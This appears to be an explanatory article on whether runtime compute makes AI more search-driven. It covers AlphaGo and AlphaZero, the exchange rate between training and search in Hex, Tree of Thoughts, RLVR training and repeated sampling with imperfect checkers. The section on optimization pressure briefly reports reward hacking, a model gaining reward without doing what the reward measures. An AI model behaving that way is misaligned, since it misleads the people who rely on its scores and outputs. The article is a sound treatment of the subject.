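# Whether test-time compute is making frontier AI more search-driven

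## Search, learned policies and compute spent at runtime

Test-time compute, also called inference compute or runtime compute, is the computation an AI system uses while working on a task rather than during training. It used to matter little for large language models, which are neural networks that continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because they began writing their answers at once. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, leading systems have written long stretches of intermediate text before answering, and users can often choose how much. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, for example, comes in three sizes with roughly five or six effort settings each (Raschka, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, 2026).

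The extra computation can go into explicit search, in which a system generates several options, scores them, and chooses or expands the best. It can instead go into running a policy for longer. A policy is a trained network that maps a situation directly to an action or, in a language model, to the next piece of text.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, described this contrast in 2022 with a pair of terms from Bayesian statistics. A direct optimizer works out its answer afresh in every situation. In simplified notation, given a situation $x$ and a measure of success $R$, it looks for

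$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a R(x, a)$$

at the moment of choosing, and more compute lets it consider more options $a$. An amortized optimizer pays in advance. Training takes a dataset $D$ of situations paired with good answers and adjusts the parameters $\phi$ of a network $f$ until its outputs lie close to those answers:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D}\big[L(f_\phi(x), a)\big]$$

Here $L$ measures the gap between the network's output and the answer in the dataset. Collecting the dataset and training on it take a lot of resources, but each new situation then requires only a run of $f$, so the initial work is spread over all later uses.

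With unlimited compute, the direct optimizer would find the best option under $R$, while the amortized one would perfectly predict what solutions in its dataset look like, even if none of those solutions are good. In Millidge's chess example, a tree-search program needs the rules and a great deal of compute, and an amortized player has to see millions of games. He also expected the two kinds of optimizer to differ in safety. The two methods are less distinct when extra compute is used to produce new training data, because a policy can then learn from whatever a search has found.

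Working systems mix the two, and AlphaGo is the standard case. Go offers about 250 legal moves per position over about 150 moves, so no computer can examine the whole tree of possible games. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, cut the tree down with two trained networks. A policy network proposes plausible moves, which narrows the tree, and a value network estimates who will win from a given position, which saves playing every line to its end. The program then runs many simulated lines from the current position. At each point in a line it follows the move with the highest

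$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average evaluation of earlier lines through that move, $P$ is the probability the policy network gave it, and $N$ counts the visits so far. A move gets its first visits because the policy network rated it likely. It goes on getting them only if the evaluations hold up. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the most visited move.

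Each part was strong by itself. One of the policy networks, with no search at all, won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. A single evaluation by the value network came close to the accuracy of playing out many games with that policy, using 1/15,000 of the computation, which shows roughly how much computation amortization can save. The full program won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Oddly, the policy network that imitated human experts worked better inside the search than the stronger one trained by self-play, presumably because humans pick a more varied set of promising moves, as Silver and colleagues suggest.

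AlphaZero, a successor that starts from random parameters, trains its policy on the results of search. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes how the system plays against itself using tree search, which produces games slightly better than those already in the training queue. The network then learns to predict the moves and outcomes of these games. As a result, it can immediately produce some moves that it previously needed search to find. This is a form of distillation, which means training a policy to reproduce directly what a slower or larger system found.

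### One puzzle, four ways

In the Game of 24, a player makes 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number exactly once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. The first step has 24 choices, since there are six pairs of numbers and four operations. The second has 12 and the third has 4, which makes 1,152 paths. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for Countdown, a closely related game in which the target varies. Checking a solution takes only seconds and is easier than finding one.

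*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, on 100 of the harder games. Its experiments include all four basic ways to spend runtime compute.

| Method | What proposes | What scores | What survives | Games solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | the model, writing one series of steps | nothing | the only answer | 4% |
| 100 chains and a vote | the model, 100 separate times | agreement among the answers | the most frequent answer | 9% |
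| Best of 100 with a checker | the model, 100 separate times | a check of the equation | an equation that passes | 49% |
| Tree search | the model, listing possible next steps | the same model, rating each partial solution | the five best partial solutions at each step | 74% |

A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, in this case three equations, each followed by the numbers left over. A longer chain uses more compute but still follows only one path. If the chain starts with 4 + 9 = 13, the remaining numbers are 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24, and the model continues to a wrong answer. Around 60% of the chains had failed by the first equation. GPT-4 did slightly better, at 7.3%, when it wrote no steps.

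Voting helps if the model gives the right answer more often than any other, which seldom happened in these games. Best-of-N means sampling N answers and returning the one that a scorer rates highest. Both methods drew 100 chains, so the rise from 9% with voting to 49% with best-of-N comes from the scorer alone. In about 40 of the 100 games, the samples included a correct equation that voting did not select.

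A scorer is anything that rates options during search or training. A verifier is a scorer that checks whether an answer or a step is correct. The verifier here is simple arithmetic, but elsewhere it may be a proof checker, a test suite for code, or another trained model. A reward model is a network trained to predict how highly people would rate an output, and developers use one when no such check exists.

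Tree search branches at the intermediate steps and spends more compute on the branches that score well. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 propose next equations from each position, then prompted it three times to rate whether reaching 24 from there was certain, possible or impossible. The search can then drop a bad opening, such as 4 + 9, after one equation. Even when it kept only one candidate per step instead of five, the method solved 45% of the games. GPT-4 scored the positions without outside information, but scoring was easier than solving the game, and often required only checking whether the remaining numbers were too big or too small.

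According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), the search visited about 70 positions per game and called the model four times for each, or some 280 calls per game. The 74% and 49% results therefore used different amounts of compute, though each call was shorter than a whole chain. GPT-4 and its percentages are long out of date, but the division of labour between proposer and scorer still applies.

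### When a single chain backtracks

Suppose a model is asked to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, using each number once, and writes this in a single sample with no outside checker: "4 + 9 = 13, leaving 10, 13 and 13. 13 + 13 = 26, and 26 − 10 = 16, which is not 24. Go back to the start. 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4 and 10. 10 − 4 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24." The model tries one option, rejects it, and returns to the original numbers to try another, so it is fair to ask whether this is search or a policy running for longer.

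In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model from scratch to write out searches as text, including the dead ends. They generated the training data by running simple search programs on 500,000 Countdown problems, and only about 57% of those searches reached a solution. The model still solved 51% of new problems, compared with 26% for an identical model trained only on the shortest correct path for each problem. Gandhi and colleagues call the model's ability to search "intrinsic", in contrast with "extrinsic" methods such as Tree of Thoughts, where a separate program selects the next branch.

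A backtracking chain can reasonably be treated as policy alone, because one network writes every token, including the one that announces a dead end, and nothing outside the network ranks or removes options. *When Does In-Context Search Help* (2026) distinguishes tree search, which prunes its failed branches, from a reasoning model, which keeps failed attempts in its context, where they influence everything it writes afterwards. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) gives an example of a scorer that has moved inside the policy. Its models learned a token meaning "go back", and their accuracy rose even when the procedure allowed no backtracking, which suggests that the token had replaced a reward model.

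Part of the resemblance to search also comes from imitation. Qin and colleagues trained one model on written-out traces of a depth-first search, which follows each line to its end before trying another, and a second model on correct solutions alone. On Countdown, the first model tended to make many mistakes on the problems where the original algorithm had made many. The second, sampled repeatedly with a checker, solved most problems within ten attempts and outperformed the first at equal compute. On Sudoku, the first model did better.

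These models do more than copy the searches they were trained on, though. The positions that the Stream of Search model visited did not closely match those of any single program it had learned from. After further training that rewarded correct answers, it solved 36% of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of those programs could solve. Qin and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning led their backtracking model to new and better strategies. Perhaps the fairest description is that such a model has amortized the procedure of searching, in that it learns during training how to try steps, judge them and backtrack, then uses that skill at runtime. The written text may not show all of the search. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, report similar exploration and backtracking in a model that deliberates without writing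 any intermediate words.

If a model's chain of thought counts as explicit search, almost any reasoning model searches whenever it reconsiders a step. A narrower definition requires a separate procedure that compares options and selects among them. Under that definition, the extent of explicit search depends on how often systems sample, score and discard candidates.

### How models learned to use long chains

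The long chains of current models came from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, usually abbreviated RLVR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training the reward comes from an automatic check of the result. OpenAI showed the effect first, with o1. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model's accuracy rose smoothly both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking, and it learned to try another approach when the current one failed. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published a full recipe about four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model writes 16 attempts. A rule checks the final answer and the format, and each attempt $i$ receives an advantage

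$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. No one rewarded length or demonstrated backtracking. The chains grew longer anyway, with more checking and more alternatives tried, and accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, climbed from 15.6% to 77.9%. In Millidge's terms this is amortization again: the sampling and scoring happen during training, and the policy keeps the benefit.

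Reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning more when the model already checks its work and backtracks. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, after identical reinforcement learning on the number game Countdown. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before the training, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked, while Llama rarely did. Llama caught up when it was first briefly fine-tuned on example reasoning chains that included these behaviors, even if the chains ended in wrong answers. Fine-tuning on chains filled with placeholder tokens did not help, which suggests that longer outputs alone were not enough.

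o1 also shows how a long chain and explicit selection add up in one system. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training, solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with a single chain, 83% with a vote among 64 chains, and 93% when a learned scorer ranked 1,000 of them. The largest gain by far appeared with one chain and no selection, although the two models may differ in more than their use of chains. A thousand samples and a scorer then added 19 points.

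### Pressure on what a model has learned

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects for outputs that score highly on an objective. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers applies more pressure than choosing the better of two, and so does training longer against the same reward. In the Game of 24 this pressure is harmless because the check is exact. Most things people want from an AI system have no exact check, and selecting hard on an imperfect scorer can lead to overoptimization, where true quality levels off or falls. DeepSeek ran into this problem in training. It used rewards based on human-preference models only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement-learning stage, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model gains reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure.

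Learned values are whatever dispositions training gives a model to favour some outcomes or actions over others. A model can have learned values without having feelings or a goal stored somewhere in its network. Value fragility is the claim that strongly optimizing an objective that is slightly wrong leads to a very bad outcome.

The subject divides into three questions:

1. Is runtime compute per task growing?
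2. Is a growing share of that compute explicit search?
3. Does either trend put more pressure on objectives that models or their scorers have learned imperfectly?

A model can use more compute without doing more separate search, as when it writes a chain of thought ten times as long. A developer can also move towards search with about the same compute by replacing one long chain with ten short ones and a checker. Optimization pressure depends on the scorer as well as on the amount of selection. Picking the best of 16 essays with a reward model involves less selection than picking the best of 1,000 proofs with a proof checker, but the reward model is much more prone to error. A model's own learned values come under pressure most directly when the model does the scoring, as GPT-4 did when it rated partial solutions in the tree search, and as any model does when it decides in the middle of a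 chain which plan to abandon.

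## Theory and board games: when runtime search replaces training

Board games give the cleanest measurements of how training and runtime compute substitute for each other, because researchers can vary the two separately and count the games won. Early chess programs relied almost entirely on runtime search. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, examined over 100 million positions per second, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports a 100-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, the previous year's computer chess champion. AlphaZero lost none of the games, though it examined only 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. It needed far less search because its network identified the most promising lines of play.

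### The AlphaZero loop

The training method comes from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, built to learn from self-play alone. A single network takes a position $s$ and produces a probability for every move, $p$, and an estimate $v$ of who will win. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy proposes moves. The network starts with random parameters, so its first proposals are worthless.
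2. Tree search improves on them. The program simulates 1,600 lines from the position, choosing moves by nearly the same rule as the original AlphaGo. At the end of each line the network evaluates the new position once, and the program averages that value into every move on the path. It then converts the visit counts into probabilities, $\pi_a \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$, where a lower $\tau$ favours the most visited move more strongly.
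3. The program draws a move from $\pi$, does the same for the other side, and plays on until the rules of Go determine the winner, $z = \pm 1$.
4. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the network's forecast towards the actual result, the second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The new network then guides the next round of games.

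Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.3. The search finds a strong reply to A several moves later and ends with 1,200 of its 1,600 visits on B and 320 on A. With $\tau = 1$, the training targets are 0.75 for B and 0.2 for A. After training on many such positions, the network gives moves like B a higher probability before any search, and the next search can use its visits to examine later moves.

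Each round therefore trains the network to reproduce part of what search had added. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching. (On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.) Two years earlier, in 2015, the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion rated only slightly higher, at 3,144, with full search on 176 graphics processors. With search, AlphaGo Zero's network reached 5,185. Search still added a large gain because a better policy also makes the search better.

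*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes the same scheme as an expert (the tree search) teaching an apprentice (the network). The network's progress depends on how much stronger the search is and how closely the network can imitate it. If the network is small, most of the gap may remain. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a model with 6.3 million parameters was rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

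Search during training and search during play are separate choices. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) examines this distinction across several kinds of agent. AlphaZero's developers used 5,000 chips to generate self-play games by search and 64 chips of a newer type to train the network on them. Much of the training compute that replaces search at runtime is therefore used for search during training.

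### The exchange rate in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between training and runtime search in Hex, a game in which two players place pieces on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex can be played on a board of any size. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against one another, using a program that plays perfectly on these boards to set the top of the scale. Over most of the range, ten times more training compute added about 500 Elo points.

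All of these models had trained with a search of 64 positions per move. Jones then took snapshots of the 9×9 models and varied their search at test time from 1 position to 512. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the test-time compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about fifteen. This held down to a search of one position, where the network plays with almost no help from search.

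Jones had expected search to need much less test-time compute than that. His explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all positions. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) adds that search, unlike training a network, produces nothing that carries over to other positions.

Jones also noticed that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. The odds would be the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won, which is the simplest form of best-of-N. Jones acknowledges that the match may be a coincidence.

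The rate also depends on how good the players already are. Villalobos and Atkinson extended the Hex experiment in *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), written for the research institute Epoch AI. Among weak players, ten times more training replaced about forty times more search. Among strong players, about thirteen times more search replaced forty times more training, because larger networks alone could not reach perfect play. The tradeoff disappeared at perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar returns to training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but the measured rate between training and search comes from Hex.

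### Chess without search

Stockfish's search can also be used to train a network that does no search itself. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from Lichess, an online chess site, and ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and took the equivalent of 8,864 days of continuous computation. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the program has the network rate each legal move once and plays the highest-rated one, without working through the opponent's replies.

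Technically, this still compares options, though only one move deep. In tests on a smaller network, a version that directly predicts Stockfish's chosen move solved 66% of chess puzzles, compared with 83% for the move-rating version. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the larger number of labels available for rating moves.

The large network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, and it solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search. Memorization can't explain the network's puzzle score, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. The network did less well against other programs. The ratings below come from a tournament and use a separate scale. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, its open-source successor, used 400 simulations per move when searching. Without search,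 each used its value network to rate the position after every legal move.

| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Network by Ruoss and colleagues | 2,299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16, its teacher | not tested | 2,711 |

Leela without search came within about 50 rating points of AlphaZero with search. But a modest search added more than 400 points to both. The distilled network remained about 400 points behind its teacher.

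On Lichess, the network was rated only 2,299 against bots, some 600 points below its rating against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups of players may not be comparable, that people resign lost games while bots play on, and that bots punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had trouble finishing won games, because when several moves looked certain to win, it could switch between plans and let the game drift towards a draw. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves once the network gave each a winning chance above 99%, so the grandmaster rating involved some search.

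Leaving out search doesn't always save compute, either. Ruoss and colleagues call their models too slow for computer tournaments. The Leela team's model in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a network designed for chess, outperformed theirs at a comparable size while using less computation. Stockfish 17, which *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls the strongest chess engine, still combines search with a neural evaluation. "Without search" refers only to what happens outside the network, since there is some evidence that chess networks look ahead internally.

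### Estimates for language models

Language models have no equivalent of the Hex experiment, so the estimates for them are rougher. Villalobos and Atkinson combined evidence on five techniques, including tree search, repeated sampling and the pruning of trained networks. They concluded that extra runtime compute replaces the most training where a program can check answers with little compute and the model can make many attempts, as in coding and formal proofs. They had low confidence in this estimate because it extrapolates over twice the range of their data. They also could not quantify the tradeoff for chain of thought, because models at the time either used it or didn't. Current reasoning models have effort settings, which make the tradeoff much easier to measure.

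In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten:

$$\text{effective OOMs} = \text{OOMs of pre-training} + 0.7 \times \text{OOMs of inference}$$

Ord's rule treats each order of magnitude of inference as equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, the initial training of a language model on large amounts of text. A hundredfold increase in inference therefore has about the same effect as a 25-fold increase in pre-training, since $10^{2 \times 0.7} = 10^{1.4} \approx 25$. Ord took the 0.7 from a range of 0.5 to 1, for which he cites Jones as well as Villalobos and Atkinson. Because the rule is partly based on Hex, it isn't independent support for the earlier figures. Ord warns against relying on it too heavily, since the benefit of inference varies so much between tasks.

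Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked this trade-off more recently using results from reasoning models. He compared top models in different bands of training compute on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models in one band used 1.6 million tokens, while models with about ten times the training compute used 111,300. He describes this as a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts give a ratio of about 14, or 1.16 orders. The ratio in inference compute may be smaller still, because models with less training are often smaller and use less compute per token. In every release period he examined, performance stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens, so extra tokens can replace training only up to a point.

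| Setting | Training compute saved | Extra runtime compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hex on a 9×9 board (Jones) | 10× | 15× |
| Most language tasks (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 10× | 10× to 100× |
| Step-by-step or divisible tasks (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 100× | 100× to 1,000× |
| Cheaply checked tasks (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 1,000× to 10,000× | 100,000× to 1,000,000× |
| Ord's rule (Forethought) | 10× | 27× |
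| GPQA at 70% (Ruiloba Portilla) | about 10× | 14×, in tokens |

### When the extra training pays off

These rates are for a single query, whereas a developer has to pay for training once and for inference every time. Suppose option A trains with $T$ operations and then spends $30c$ on each query, most of it on search. Option B trains with $10T$ and gives equally good answers for $3c$. Over $n$ queries, B is cheaper when

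$$10T + 3cn < T + 30cn \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n > \frac{T}{3c}$$

With $T = 10^{26}$ and $c = 10^{15}$, which are invented but plausible figures, the two options break even at about 33 billion queries, when each has used $1.1 \times 10^{27}$ operations in total. Villalobos and Atkinson illustrate commercial demand with 300 million queries a day. At that rate, A's total compute passes B's after 111 days and is about two and a half times B's after a year. For a million queries, A needs about a tenth of B's total.

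A larger training run normally also produces a larger network, and Ord estimates that ten times the training makes each use about three times as expensive. If this raises B's cost per query from $3c$ to $9c$, the break-even point moves to about 43 billion queries.

This favours more training and less search for common tasks such as routine questions and simple edits. Developers can also save on inference by training a smaller model on more text. According to Graphcore Research's *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, this becomes worthwhile at about a billion expected requests. A rare and valuable task, such as finding one important proof, favours search because nobody will run it often enough to justify a training run ten times larger. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expected companies to run their widely available models with little inference compute and to reserve heavier use for internal work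 or a few customers.

Distillation can also justify a compute-heavy search, because a policy trained on the result can then answer billions of queries. Ord suggests that language models might improve through repeated rounds of search and distillation, as AlphaGo Zero did, with long reasoning in place of tree search. He adds that the process might stall quickly or need ever larger models. If it works, a task that needs heavy search today may need little in the next model, and developers may use search on harder tasks instead.

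### Exact rules and exact results

AlphaZero searched with a perfect simulator of the game, so it knew exactly which position would follow any move. Most tasks outside games have no such simulator. Its successor MuZero learned its own model of what follows each action, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. But *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that this model could become increasingly inaccurate for behaviour unlike the behaviour that produced its training data. Search helps most when it finds a good move the policy would have overlooked, but a learned model is least reliable for those moves. Language models have had trouble even with the rules of games. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) notes that they struggled to play even tic-tac-toe reliably, and its experiments use a model specially trained to keep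 track of the board.

The other advantage of games is that the rules determine who wins. However misleading the network's evaluations are, training corrects the network against this result, $z$. Even so, more search does not fix every error in a Go network. Formal proofs and software with a thorough test suite come close to having a result like $z$, but business plans and essays do not. If training copies the choices of a search that uses a learned scorer, the policy can learn the scorer's mistakes and repeat them later without any search at runtime.

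## Language-model experiments on sampling, verifiers and tree search

Language models usually work without rules that determine which answer is correct, so experiments on their test-time compute have to measure both how often a model produces a right answer and how reliably a scorer can pick it out. The basic experiments date from 2024 and used models far weaker than current ones, so their percentages are out of date, but the arithmetic behind them applies to any model.

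### Repeated sampling

The simplest way to spend more compute is to ask the same question many times. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that $k$ attempts include at least one right answer is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For $p = 1\%$, this gives 63% at 100 samples and 99% at 500.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how far this goes in practice on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. They call the share of problems with at least one correct sample "coverage". For each problem $i$ they drew $N$ samples, up to 10,000, counted the correct ones, $C_i$, and estimated the coverage of any smaller number $k$ as

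$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\left(1 - \frac{\binom{N-C_i}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right)$$

where $P$ is the number of problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $N$ are all wrong.

One of the five sets was SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, where each project's own tests can check a proposed fix. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the problems in one attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Sampling could also save money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

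The model's chance of success varied widely between problems. If it had been 15.9% on every problem, 25 attempts would have fixed almost 99% of them. But 44% were still unsolved after 250 attempts, so the model's chance must have been close to zero on many. Repeated sampling helps only if the model has some chance of solving the problem. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, 10,000 samples raised the share solved by the small model Gemma-2B from 0.02% to 7.1%. The Pythia models, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none.

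Coverage is useful only if something can find the correct sample. Tests and proof checkers do this automatically, but ordinary mathematics problems have no such check. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick the right answers by majority vote, by reward model, and by a vote weighted with reward-model scores. The method that improved most over the same range raised its accuracy from 40.5% to 41.4%.

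Voting was bound to miss rare correct answers, but the reward model's failure is more surprising. To check whether the rare correct answers were lucky guesses with nonsense reasoning, which no scorer could recognise, the researchers read 105 chains of thought that had led to correct answers on GSM8K, an easier set of school maths problems. More than 90% were sound, so at least on those problems there was good reasoning for a scorer to detect.

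### Why the curves look straight

Coverage often rises in nearly a straight line when the number of samples is on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the number by ten. OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy against thinking time looks much the same. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Toby Ord argues that people misread such charts. A straight line means

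$$\text{accuracy} \approx \alpha + \beta \log_{10} C$$

where $C$ is compute, so every further $\beta$ percentage points cost ten times as much as the last. Rising costs of this kind are typical of brute force, meaning the same basic attempt over and over.

Brute force can produce the line. Suppose a model's chance $p$ of solving a problem on one attempt varies across a benchmark, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 10,000 to 1. With $k$ attempts, the model mostly solves the problems where $p$ is above roughly $1/k$. Each tenfold increase in attempts, such as from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000, therefore raises accuracy by about 25 percentage points, although the model never learns from an attempt or improves on one.

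o1's straight line is therefore no evidence that it reasons with more skill than a model that guesses repeatedly. Ord's own guess was that o1 does better than brute force, but OpenAI had left the numbers off the compute axis, so nobody outside could check. He makes a similar complaint about the first results of its successor o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The strongest setting used over 1,000 times as much compute per task as o1's lowest, and the chart contained no point where the two models had spent the same amount.

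A curve that rises more steeply than the one for brute force, or levels off at a higher accuracy, would be better evidence. Ord's example of a steeper curve is alpha-beta pruning, a method for skipping branches of a game tree that cannot affect the choice of move. It halves the exponent in the amount of computation the search needs, so accuracy climbs twice as fast when computation is plotted on a logarithmic axis. A curve that only moves to the left reduces the computation needed by a constant factor, which he considers a more ordinary kind of progress. Brown and colleagues found such shifts within model families. Small and large models from one family had coverage curves with nearly the same slope, and the better models needed fewer samples by a roughly constant factor.

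### Checkers that pass wrong answers

Real checkers make mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and also passes a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $f = 2\%$, this is 34%. The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula. Going from 1 attempt to 100 raises the chance that some answer passes from 3% to 95%, but about two thirds of accepted answers are still wrong. For accepted answers to be right 90% of the time, the checker could pass only about one wrong answer in 900. A stronger model also helps: with $p = 10\%$ and the same checker, 85% of accepted answers are right. (The formula assumes that the system returns the first answer that passes. A vote among several accepted answers can do better if the wrong ones disagree with each other.)

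Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, looked for this ceiling in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. Each set has basic tests and an extended version with many more. The researchers used the basic tests as the checker and the extended ones to judge whether a solution was actually correct. In one task, a program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution that turned decimals into whole numbers still passed because the basic tests contained no decimals.

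Weaker models produced more of these false passes. For some of them the rate was so high that unlimited sampling could not match one attempt by GPT-4o. This happens whenever

$$P_{\text{strong}}(\text{correct}) > P_{\text{weak}}(\text{correct} \mid \text{passes the tests})$$

A few tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the effect, so better tests would raise the ceiling considerably.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the proportion of false passes grows with the number of attempts. This happens even though the attempts are independent, because tasks differ in difficulty. A model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard tasks, where a pass is more likely to be false.

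A simple example with invented numbers reproduces the effect. Half the tasks have $p = 50\%$ and half have $p = 1\%$, with $f = 2\%$ for both. The system stops at the first answer that passes. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a right answer accepted | Tasks with a wrong answer accepted | Average points per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 1.5% | 0.20 |
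| 3 | 44.7% | 3.7% | 0.30 |
| 10 | 53.4% | 9.7% | 0.15 |
| 30 | 59.0% | 20.8% | −0.24 |
| Unlimited | 65.8% | 34.2% | −0.71 |

Three attempts are best here, even if compute costs nothing. With the same penalty on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. Many more attempts can be worthwhile if the penalty for wrong answers is small, but if it is large enough, it is best not to try at all.

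A checker can also reject right answers, which does less damage because the model can try again. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions through the tests for 122 CodeContests problems, and some of these solutions failed the tests for 35 of the problems. In 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave different results on the same code from one run to the next.

### Searching one step at a time

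Best-of-N scores only finished answers, while a step-level reward model (or process reward model) rates each intermediate step, as GPT-4 did with its own steps in the Game of 24.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared three ways to use such a scorer. They ran PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on 500 MATH problems with budgets of up to 256 solutions per problem. To train the scorer without human labels, they had the model finish its solutions several times from each step and used the results to estimate how promising that step was.

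Besides best-of-N, they tested two kinds of tree search, beam search and lookahead search. With a budget of 16 and a width of 4, beam search draws 16 first steps, keeps the four that score highest, draws four continuations of each, and repeats. Lookahead search does the same but writes up to $k$ further steps before it scores the current one, which makes the scores more accurate but takes $k+1$ times the compute.

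Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up behind. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same compute, even though it comes closest to AlphaGo's search. The results also depended on the difficulty of the problems, which Snell and colleagues sorted into five groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew. In the next two, it consistently beat best-of-N. No method helped much with the hardest group.

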